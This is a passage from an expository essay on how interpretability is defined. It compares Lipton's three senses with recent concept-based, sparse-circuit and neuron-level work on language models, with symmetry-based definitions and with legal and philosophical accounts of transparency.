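This looks like an additive model, except that its inputs are concept activations computed by a neural network that holds 96% of the model's parameters, rather than features such as age that come from a form. A reader can see that the concept "football" added 3 points but not why the model detected football in the text.

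The exact split is also less informative than it seems. Since the residual is whatever the concepts leave over, the three parts add up to $h$ no matter what the concepts are. Attaching a layer of random concepts to any language model would give an equally exact split. Madsen and colleagues recognise this danger, and most of their method trains the model to rely on the concepts. During training, they randomly delete the residual and often replace the model's own concept activations with labels from annotated text, so that the last step learns to work from the labelled concepts.

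### Five conditions and three senses

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability relative to a particular way of attributing an output, such as to concepts or to words in the prompt. Their definition requires the training procedure to produce models that meet five conditions. Most of these conditions are closely related to one of Lipton's senses, but none matches exactly.

| Condition | What it requires | Closest sense |
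|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output | Decomposability |
| Agreement | The contributions predict, within a stated tolerance, what an edit does to the score | Simulatability, for edits only |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such edits | None, though it concerns training |
| Interpretation | Each concept's description fits what the model uses it for | Decomposability |
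| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction | Decomposability, by degree |

Agreement is the condition that lets a person calculate the effect of an edit. With the contributions listed, anyone can subtract 3 from 8. This calculation works only for edits at the concept layer, with the residual held fixed. Steerling's usual method of *steering*, which pushes the model towards a concept, adds the concept's numbers at earlier layers, and the listed contributions don't predict the effect. Madsen and colleagues tried steering with 72 concepts at the end of the main training run. Roughly a third never became active, however hard they pushed, and the text became less fluent. They attributed this to the training, which had never included such pushes, so it was a problem of validity. They then added a steering phase to a further round of training.

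The validity of Steerling's attributions to the prompt depends on how the model was trained. Steerling is a *diffusion language model*, trained to fill in masked tokens, so it can treat a mask as missing information. An ordinary language model isn't trained on masked tokens, so its response to one may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. However, Steerling's attribution method moves gradually from the mask to the real token and adds up the effects along the way. Training included both endpoints but not the mixtures between them, so it only partly supports the validity of these attributions.

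The definition is about a training procedure, but algorithmic transparency is missing from the list. The procedure fixes each concept's location and name in every model it produces, but it doesn't guarantee convergence or a unique solution. Madsen and colleagues could forecast some results from smaller models. They predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. They did not foresee that their schedule for masking tokens, which had looked slightly better in small trials, would lower the full-sized model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak.

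In Lipton's terms, Madsen and colleagues claim decomposability for one layer. The paper's title could be read more broadly, but they write that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency", and they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

### Whether the names fit, and how much they cover

That claim depends on the names accurately describing the concepts. Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages of text. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and a language model named each cluster. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. A fluent name could still belong to a meaningless cluster, so they tested a sample on people.

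Nine people saw lists of words unusually common in passages with a given concept, and tried to name what the words had in common. Across 100 concepts, they found a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names borrowed from neighbouring concepts 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose the neighbour.

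The names are therefore about as good as those people would write from the same evidence. But the participants judged words from the annotated text and saw nothing Steerling had computed, so their judgments don't show whether the model uses "football" to mean football. The evidence on that comes from a language model, which rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Even a good match would not rule out what Madsen and colleagues call *concept leakage*. In their example, a concept named "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The contributions would still add up correctly, but an auditor looking for gender would find no sign of it.

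Known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the scores on average, and the residual accounts for the rest. In the invented example, this coverage is 87.5%, because the concepts contribute 7 of the 8 points, with 4.5 coming from known concepts. Coverage would be the same if the known concepts contributed 0.5 points and the unknown ones 6.5, but a reader would learn almost nothing.

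Madsen and colleagues could have raised coverage to 100% by removing the residual, but they kept it because the model was too much weaker without it. This is the paper's most direct evidence of a trade-off between interpretability and performance. They otherwise report that the concept layer reduces performance only slightly. In smaller models trained with and without the layer, the reduction was small and stayed constant across model sizes. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in their data and in how they generate text.

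### Networks with very few connections

OpenAI researchers tried to make the inside of the network readable as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. Unlike the lasso, their method fixes the number of zeros directly, by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the network after every training step and zeroing the rest. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

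Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest *circuit* that could still do it. The program froze parts of the network at their average values and kept a part active only if the task needed it. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. They measured its size by counting *edges*, the non-zero weights that connect its parts. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the network did depend on it.

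One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, decides whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Early in the network, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. A person can follow the whole computation, and each step has a meaning, so the circuit is simulatable and decomposable.

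Another circuit, with seven nodes and four edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and a single one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and both the complete model and ordinary models of similar ability made it. Because the researchers knew what the model's parts did, they could anticipate its response to a changed input, which most participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment could not do for a much smaller network.

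Both circuits were favourable cases. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day for each. The meanings they found also describe what the parts do in the task more than what they do in the model as a whole. The quotation-mark circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network. Some of its parts kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not.

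*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, which Lipton's definition of decomposability also covers. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. By that count, almost any model with 999 zeros in every 1,000 weights would look decomposable, so the share among the non-zero weights is the informative figure.

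Even a model with ten million non-zero weights would take a person more than a year to work through at two seconds per step. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models are also so inefficient to train and run that the researchers doubt they will ever match the leading models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model to stand in for an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two. The results are preliminary, and anyone who reads the sparse model to understand the ordinary one is relying on another approximation, with the risks that Rudin described for post-hoc explanations.

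### Neurons that may have meanings already

Both projects assume that ordinary training leaves a network's parts without clear meanings, which was the standard view for several years. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained this by *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron for several concepts. Many therefore stopped interpreting individual neurons and trained a second model, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a network's activity in terms of features with clearer meanings.

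In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits and warns that the percentage depends on how one counts weak activity and what one regards as a single thing.

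The second choice matters a lot for decomposability. One of the essay's examples is a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron might think it has two unrelated jobs, whereas someone who watched it develop can see that one job branched out.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, count differently, looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has a single meaning by its output because it adds "John" both times. On this measure, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once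 in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The result doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the measure doesn't rule out neurons that contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the meanings are precise enough to use. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second AI model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this comparison is fairly easy because random text seldom has anything to do with the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with activity simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

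If these findings hold up, ordinary language models are already partly decomposable. Other parts of the network may be harder to read than the neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition is unlikely in the neurons but does occur in the residual stream, the shared channel that carries information between layers.

Meaningful neurons also do little to make a model simulatable. Some narrow tasks need only a few of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Keeping a model's predictions almost unchanged in general takes far more. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising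 by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading a short description of each of those 286,000 neurons, at two seconds apiece, would take nearly a week and cover only one token.

### Built in or discovered afterwards

Steerling's additive scores and the zeros in OpenAI's models are built in, so they hold for every model the training procedure produces, and nobody has to examine the model to confirm them. But researchers discover the meanings of ordinary neurons by studying a particular trained model. They have to look for those meanings again after retraining, and can check them only on the text they try. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this problem about Goodfire's descriptions, arguing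 that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in untested situations, but that a description fitting one collection of text may fail on another.

Researchers looking for meanings in a network can also find ones that aren't there. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a brain scan of a dead fish that appeared to show a response to human emotions because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper points out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers who claim that neurons have meanings therefore need to compare their results with those from something that has no meanings to find, such as a network with random weights. One practical check is whether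 the meanings are useful for a task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Building a property into a model doesn't remove the need for such checks, because designers can guarantee the form of a calculation more easily than its meaning. Gao and colleagues fixed the number of connections in advance but had to work out afterwards what each circuit did. Guide Labs chose its concept names before training and penalised overlap between the known and unknown concepts, but the overlap still rose sharply in the last third of the main training run.

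Choosing names in advance still has a practical advantage. An auditor who wants to know how much a medical concept contributed to an answer can look it up in Steerling's list, which will be the same after retraining. In an ordinary network, the auditor first has to find neurons that represent the concept, if there are any. Steerling's 100,000 unknown concepts are part of the calculation by design, but they are no easier to use than those neurons because someone still has to find out what they mean.

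## Whether one definition can replace the three

Guide Labs needed five conditions to define inherent interpretability for a single language model. Other researchers hope to find one definition that covers scorecards, trees and language models. Lipton doubted one definition could work, because he thought interpretability was several distinct ideas under one name rather than "a monolithic concept".

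### The argument against a single property

The case for Lipton's view has two premises. The first is that each of the three senses fails for some kind of model that researchers routinely call interpretable. They call decision trees interpretable, though a tree can have thousands of nodes, and sparse linear models, though a weight can belong to a suppressor variable. They would also call a five-line scorecard interpretable without asking what search produced it.

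A model can have one of the properties and lack another. A decision tree with three tests on pixels is simulatable but not decomposable. An additive model with 300 curves for familiar features is decomposable but not simulatable. Ridge regression on a million random features is algorithmically transparent but neither simulatable nor decomposable, while a scorecard produced by an unexplained search is simulatable and decomposable but not algorithmically transparent. Someone told only that a model is inherently interpretable therefore can't tell which property it has, and knowing that it has one isn't enough to infer the others.

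This does not prove that a single definition is impossible, because people might be using a well-defined word carelessly. One could define "interpretable" as simulatable and say that anyone who applies it to a huge tree is mistaken. This rule would be clear, but it would exclude Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, which has 56 terms and which many researchers regard as exemplary. Requiring all three properties would exclude even more models, including every scorecard of unknown origin, while requiring at least one would admit the model with a million random features, which nobody can make sense of.

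Each of these definitions is coherent, but none matches how people use the word "interpretable", so a reader can't assume any of them unless the author states it or the context makes it clear. For example, in a paper about risk scores that nurses add up at the bedside, "interpretable" almost certainly means simulatable.

### Degrees and clusters

A common reply is that models differ in interpretability because it comes in degrees. Räz (2024) defends a graded notion in *ML interpretability*. Most philosophers who write about the subject start with neural networks, but Räz starts with the models that everyone finds easy to interpret. Räz asks only how well a person can grasp the function that a trained model computes, for example by changing an input and watching the output, or by picturing the function's shape. The paper leaves aside training, inner workings and whether the model is right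 about the world.

One advantage of treating interpretability as a matter of degree is that nobody has to decide how many leaves a tree can have before it stops being interpretable. On this view, each extra split makes the tree a little less interpretable.

But even within this narrow question, Räz finds two quite different kinds of interpretability. People understand a linear model through the form of its equation, and a tree through the way it divides up the cases. In a linear model, adding one to a feature has the same effect everywhere, so a person who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. In the iris tree, by contrast, lengthening a petal from 2 cm to 3 cm changes the predicted species but lengthening it from 1 cm to 2 cm does not, and neither fact helps to predict what happens at another branch.

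Räz also looks for a mathematical property that linear models and small trees share. Small trees are in general not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone (always rising or always falling with a feature). For features measured on a continuous scale, the case Räz considers, the only functions that both types of model can represent are constants, which give the same prediction for everyone. With a single yes-or-no feature, a one-test tree and a linear model can be the same function written differently.

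One method, multivariate adaptive regression splines, combines the two types. It adds up functions that are zero on one side of a cut-off and rise in a straight line on the other, along with products of such functions. It chooses the final model by balancing accuracy against simplicity, which it measures by adding two penalties, one taken from linear models and one from trees. Räz points out that no theory determines how to weight the two penalties relative to each other.

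Any single scale for Lipton's three senses has to weight them, and which model ranks higher can depend on the weights. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that the five-line scorecard gets 9 for simulatability, 9 for decomposability and 1 for algorithmic transparency, while ridge regression on 300 familiar features gets 2, 8 and 10. With equal weights, the ridge model scores higher, 20 to 19. If simulatability counts double, the scorecard scores higher, 28 to 22. A nurse and a hospital's software team would reasonably choose different weights. Models can have each property to different degrees, but this doesn't reduce the three properties to one.

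Another possibility is that "interpretable" works like "healthy", which covers several properties, such as good blood pressure and sound lungs. "Healthy" is a useful word because these properties tend to occur together, so a doctor who finds one problem has reason to look for others. "Interpretable" may be useful in the same way if simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency also tend to occur together.

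The three properties mostly occur together in short scorecards that use familiar features and are fitted by a standard method, which may be why the label caused little trouble for so long. But the same design choice can improve one property and damage another. For example, a stronger lasso penalty shortens the formula and makes it easier to simulate, but it can also make the choice between two correlated features arbitrary. In language models the properties are almost completely separate, since a network can have many meaningful neurons and still be impossible for a person to simulate. Treating interpretability as a cluster of properties therefore works for the models the label was first applied to, but gives little guidance about newer ones.

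### Rudin's constraints on the form of a model

Rudin, the best-known advocate of inherently interpretable models, agrees with Lipton that "there can never be a single definition", because what counts as interpretable depends on the field. Instead, Rudin describes such models as usually restricted in form, either to make them useful to someone or to make them obey what experts know about the subject. The restriction may be sparsity, additivity, a law of physics, or the requirement that the output never falls as some feature rises.

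This allows for a wide range of models. Rudin's spectrum runs from fully transparent models, where people understand how all the features jointly produce the output, to models with only a light restriction, such as a complicated function that must rise with one of its features.

A large neural network with that restriction has none of Lipton's three properties. But if a lender's network can never lower an applicant's score because of higher income, a regulator can rely on this for every possible applicant without reading the network. A tree with thousands of leaves offers no such assurance. Rudin's description therefore covers a kind of knowledge that Lipton's list omits.

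As a definition, however, it would exclude very little, because almost any restriction is useful to someone. A network that a company had restricted to run quickly on a phone would qualify. An expert would still have to decide which restrictions matter in a given field. That suits a researcher who is building a model together with doctors or engineers, as Rudin recommends, but when a company calls its product interpretable, an outsider could not tell from this definition what they can expect to understand.

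### Predicting the output as a definition

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, tried to give one definition for every case. They call a model interpretable to a person if the model and the person reach the same results from the same inputs, once someone has translated the model's variables into the person's terms. The technical name is *inference equivariance*. In symbols, with $m$ for the model, $h$ for the person's own reasoning and $\tau$ for the translation, the requirement is

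$$\tau\big(m(x)\big)=h\big(\tau(x)\big)\qquad\text{for every input }x$$

A diagram shows the same thing as two routes from the top left to the bottom right:

$$\begin{array}{ccc}
\text{model's input} & \xrightarrow{\ \ \text{model}\ \ } & \text{model's output}\\[4pt]
{\scriptstyle\text{translate}}\big\downarrow & & \big\downarrow{\scriptstyle\text{translate}}\\[4pt]
\text{input in human terms} & \xrightarrow{\ \ \text{person}\ \ } & \text{output in human terms}
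\end{array}$$

Mathematicians say such a diagram *commutes* if both routes always lead to the same place. In the paper's example, a model processes pictures of the digits 0 and 1 in various colours. Its first feature is 1 if the digit is a one, its second is 1 if the digit is red, and its output is 1 if the digit is even. Given the input (0, 0), the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A person can instead translate the input first. The digit isn't a one and isn't red, so it is a zero, which is even, and both routes give the same answer.

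Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle to someone with the right translation and knowledge. They also conclude that interpretability is a spectrum, because the diagram may commute for some inputs and not others, and that nobody can confirm it by checking every input. Even a picture of only 10 by 10 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

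The digit example also shows that checking only some inputs can mislead people. The paper's table lists a red zero, a zero that isn't red and a one that isn't red. A person who thinks the rule is "even unless it is a one" gets all three right, and so does someone who thinks it is "even unless it is a one that isn't red". The two rules give different answers for a one that is red, which is not in the table.

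In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) no longer treat the ability to predict a model's output as the whole definition, calling it "essential (but not enough)". They argue that checking every input is impossible for all but tiny models, that some translations distort the meaning of the variables, and that a person who can predict the outputs may still not understand how the model behaves internally.

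The last reason shows that the property is insufficient, whereas the first concerns only how to verify it. The diagram contains only inputs and outputs, so any two models that always give the same outputs will both pass or both fail. An additive model with stepped curves and its equivalent tree therefore get the same verdict, though the curves are far easier to read. Some participants in Popowski and colleagues' study also predicted a ranking well while misunderstanding the rule behind it.

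Being able to predict a model's outputs may not be essential to interpretability. A doctor can object to the pneumonia model's asthma term without being able to predict any patient's score. Requiring prediction makes simulatability central to the definition and excludes models that people understand only part by part.

### Four symmetries

Barbiero and colleagues add three more requirements to fill the gaps. They call all four *symmetries*, a term from mathematics and physics for something that stays the same when something else changes.

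*Information invariance* requires a short summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output. If ten yes-or-no facts about a picture determine the model's answer, a person has to consider $2^{10}$ = 1,024 cases instead of $10^{30}$. Once those facts are known, the colour of a background pixel should not affect the answer.

*Concept-closure invariance* requires the model's variables to mean what the person's words mean. For example, "black" can be translated as the French "noir", which applies to the same objects, but not as "un" (one). This condition gives a formal reason not to count trees and additive models on raw pixels as interpretable.

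*Structural invariance* requires the model to have a form that the person can reason with. The paper's example has the same pattern as the two drugs discussed earlier, where patients react badly if they take exactly one. Someone who can think only in weighted sums can't represent this pattern. In any weighted sum, the score for taking neither drug plus the score for taking both equals the score for taking only A plus the score for taking only B, but in this pattern the first two scores are low and the last two are high. Someone who can think in branches ("if A, then check B") can represent it easily, so the same model is interpretable to one person and not to the other.

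Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that a model is interpretable if it satisfies all four conditions for a particular person, though they accept that later research may require more symmetries. Murphy wrote in 2023 that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability will ever exist. Barbiero and colleagues reply that a definition can be universal and still refer to a particular person, because the formula takes the person as given.

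That reply succeeds, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the word on its own, because the definition can't be applied to a model until someone specifies the person and the translation. Lipton and his critics thus arrive at nearly the same practical demand. The definition also doesn't merge the properties, since it requires four conditions at once and a model can meet some but not others. Two of the conditions, predicting outputs and having a suitable form, are close to simulatability, and concept closure covers much of decomposability. No condition corresponds to algorithmic transparency, because the definition concerns the trained model and not the training procedure.

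### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, first published in June 2026) turns the idea into a procedure. The procedure starts from premises about what counts as interpretable for a given user, who might be an expert, a group or another AI system. It derives symmetries from those premises, then uses the symmetries to derive measures of how far a model violates them. Developers can then penalise violations during training, which makes them less common, or design the model so that they cannot occur.

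The paper applies this to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and finds three symmetries. If a change makes an object look rounder to the user, the model's score for "round" must also rise. If a change leaves all the shared concepts as they were, the output must stay the same. And the output must depend on the concepts in a way the user can handle, such as a straight line. For a straight line, the value at any point equals the average of the values at equal distances on either side. The function $c^2$ fails this test at $c=3$, where its value is 9 but the average of its values at 2 and 4 is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10.

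These measurements can reveal faults that a model's accuracy would not. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a picture of a digit in increasingly strong red and asked three models that handle both images and text which copies were redder. The models' answers mostly differed from one another and often from the true order. Two of the models could give different answers when the same two pictures were swapped. For the weakest of the three, the researchers then matched each picture to the most similar one in a set of examples already sorted by redness. This recovered the correct order without retraining, so the model had the information but was not using it.

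The second symmetry needs a more elaborate measure, but a simple case shows how it works. Suppose a model's output is 3 × size + 4 × texture, and size is the only concept it shares with the user. The violation is the share of the output's sensitivity that does not come from size:

$$1-\frac{3^2}{3^2+4^2}=0.64$$

A violation of 0 means the output depends only on shared concepts, and 1 means it doesn't depend on them at all. Barbiero and colleagues applied the general version to Qwen2.5, a language model they asked to write out its reasoning along with its answer. The violation was consistently above 0.8, which they take as evidence that the written reasoning had little to do with how the model chose its next words. For Steerling, the violation fell below 0.1 once they counted the 500 or so most active named concepts. They had first removed the unnamed concepts from the calculation, so this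 result doesn't describe the model as people normally run it.

The size of a violation also depends on the units. Recording texture in units a hundred times smaller makes its values a hundred times larger and reduces its weight to 0.04. The violation in the example then falls from 0.64 to almost zero, although the model's predictions are the same. A violation of zero stays zero in any units, so the measure is better at showing whether a model satisfies the symmetry than how much it fails.

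Barbiero and colleagues compare existing methods and find that linear models and decision trees fail all three symmetry tests, while Steerling partly passes the first and passes the other two. This reverses the usual ranking. They argue that a linear model only assumes that its inputs mean what the user thinks they mean, and that without this assumption the other two tests have nothing to apply to. This objection is fair when the inputs are pixels. But when a formula uses a patient's age, the hospital's form defines that input, so the model does not need to guarantee its meaning. The comparison shows which designs build in a shared vocabulary, but it does not show which models people understand.

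The judgement that Steerling passes the third symmetry is also generous. The last step of its calculation is linear, so it has the right form, but it adds up contributions from more than 33,000 named concepts. The paper assumes that a rule with a thousand conditions would be too long for anyone to process, and it concedes that even 500 concepts are hard for a person to inspect. The linearity test checks a function's shape but ignores its length, and Lipton's simulatability is mostly about length.

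Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. To support this, they trained several small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model that could use only the concepts had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, an extra component that can use anything in the text, closed most of the gap. In their preferred design, the residual can't influence the concept-based part during training, so users can switch it off and get exactly the model that the concepts alone would have produced.

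That guarantee is valuable, but users still have to choose between an accurate version of the model and a readable one, although the design makes it easy to switch. With the residual off, the model predicted text about as poorly as the one that never had a residual. Turning it on improves accuracy, but the output can then change when no concept has changed, which violates the second symmetry.

Barbiero and colleagues say that their third symmetry captures simulatability and decomposability, and they leave algorithmic transparency aside. They compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but equally consistent geometry. On that comparison, the Standard Interpretable Model is a method for producing definitions, and different users will arrive at different ones.

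### A different set of three

Philosophers of science have divided transparency in other ways. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three forms, with both scientific software and machine learning in mind.

| Form | What a person knows | A problem it can help people find |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which rules the system follows overall | Improvised fixes that have changed what a climate model does |
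| Structural | How the code carries out those rules | Integration errors in two standard cosmology programs, which researchers found by comparing their results |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | Cosmic rays that corrupt the data of telescopes on balloons |

Creel argues that each form of transparency can exist without the others, much as Lipton's senses can. But the two lists don't match one to one. Creel's structural transparency covers most of simulatability and decomposability. Functional transparency combines Lipton's algorithmic transparency with knowledge of the rule that training produced, which Lipton treats separately. Run transparency has no counterpart in Lipton, although a corrupted file can make even a simple model predict wrongly.

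Creel also criticises simulatability directly. Lipton speaks of a person stepping through the calculation for an input, but a program may have one path that is easy to trace and a thousand that are impossible. It would be odd to call a program transparent because people can trace the one path that ends at once in an error message. The definition could instead require that people be able to trace every path. Creel replies that they would then need a map of how the parts fit together, and that their understanding would really come from this map.

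Two careful writers have each identified three kinds of transparency but disagree about what they are, so there is probably nothing special about the number three. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests a more flexible scheme in which a claim names both the part of machine learning to be explained and the part used to explain it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that transparency may be either a property of a system or a description of what a person is in a position to know. On the second reading, a scorecard could be transparent to a nurse but opaque to the patient, so a single label for the scorecard could not be right for both.

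### Whether the purpose decides

Creel concludes that a single form of transparency can be enough for a particular goal. This suggests asking what someone needs to do with the model instead of searching for a definition.

A defendant who suspects a mistake in a risk score needs to retrace one calculation. Creel's objection to simulatability doesn't apply here, because the defendant doesn't need anyone to be able to trace the other paths. The judge in the same case needs to know which factors the score leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, that judges are supposed to add this themselves, and that many may not know it. They could learn this from a public list of the model's features, even if the formula were much too long to work through.

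To contest a decision, a person needs more than the ability to retrace it. Lipton argued in 2016 that an explanation helps with this only if it gives clear reasons that someone could show to be false and a way to correct the decision if they are. He added that hardly any published work on interpretability dealt with the problem.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. EU data-protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the customer could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every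 step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result.

Under this ruling, publishing a model does not by itself explain its decisions, and neither does a worksheet that a patient person could follow to the end. The requirement to describe what the company actually did also counts against post-hoc explanations that only approximate the model. But the Court was considering complex formulas. A list of three if-then rules might well meet the requirement, since such a list is a concise account of the procedure. The Court also suggested providing information about how other data would have changed the result, and a program can work this out for many models that nobody can read.

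Purposes can also conflict. Lipton points out that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Some of the model's features are easy to manipulate. For example, people can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same, even though this doesn't make them more able to repay. Applicants who know how scores are calculated can contest theirs, but others can use the same knowledge to inflate their scores, which may make the lender's predictions worse.

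Learning about the world often requires knowledge of causes, as in the flu example, and none of Lipton's three properties provides it. Räz therefore separates understanding a model from understanding something with it, and sets the second aside. Lipton thought linear models had the better record in studying nature but knew of no theoretical reason for it.

Of the three properties, only algorithmic transparency helps a hospital that refits its model every month, because simulatability and decomposability describe a model that the hospital is about to replace.

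Asking about the purpose is therefore more informative than asking whether a model is interpretable. But people often reuse models for purposes the makers did not have in mind, and a flaw like the asthma term may matter only for the new purpose. A developer who checks only the property that the first purpose requires may leave the next user without the property they need.

If the purpose determines what is needed from a model, the concept of interpretability may be unnecessary. According to Räz, the philosopher Krishnan (2020) agrees that the term lacks a clear meaning and questions whether interpretability is an important problem in its own right. Several of the purposes above support this doubt, because software can serve them without a person having to understand the model. It can recalculate a defendant's score, search for the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, and test a retrained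 model on new patients.

However, all of these checks require someone to know what to look for. The asthma pattern, for example, would have passed any accuracy test. Creel describes how researchers at Google had a neural network generate pictures of what it took to be a dumbbell. The pictures included arms, probably because the network had mostly seen dumbbells in people's hands. Creel thinks the researchers probably would not have noticed this from the network's correct answers alone. People need some way of looking inside a model to find faults they haven't thought to test for, but the Google researchers did this with a post-hoc method, on a network that has never counted as inherently interpretable.
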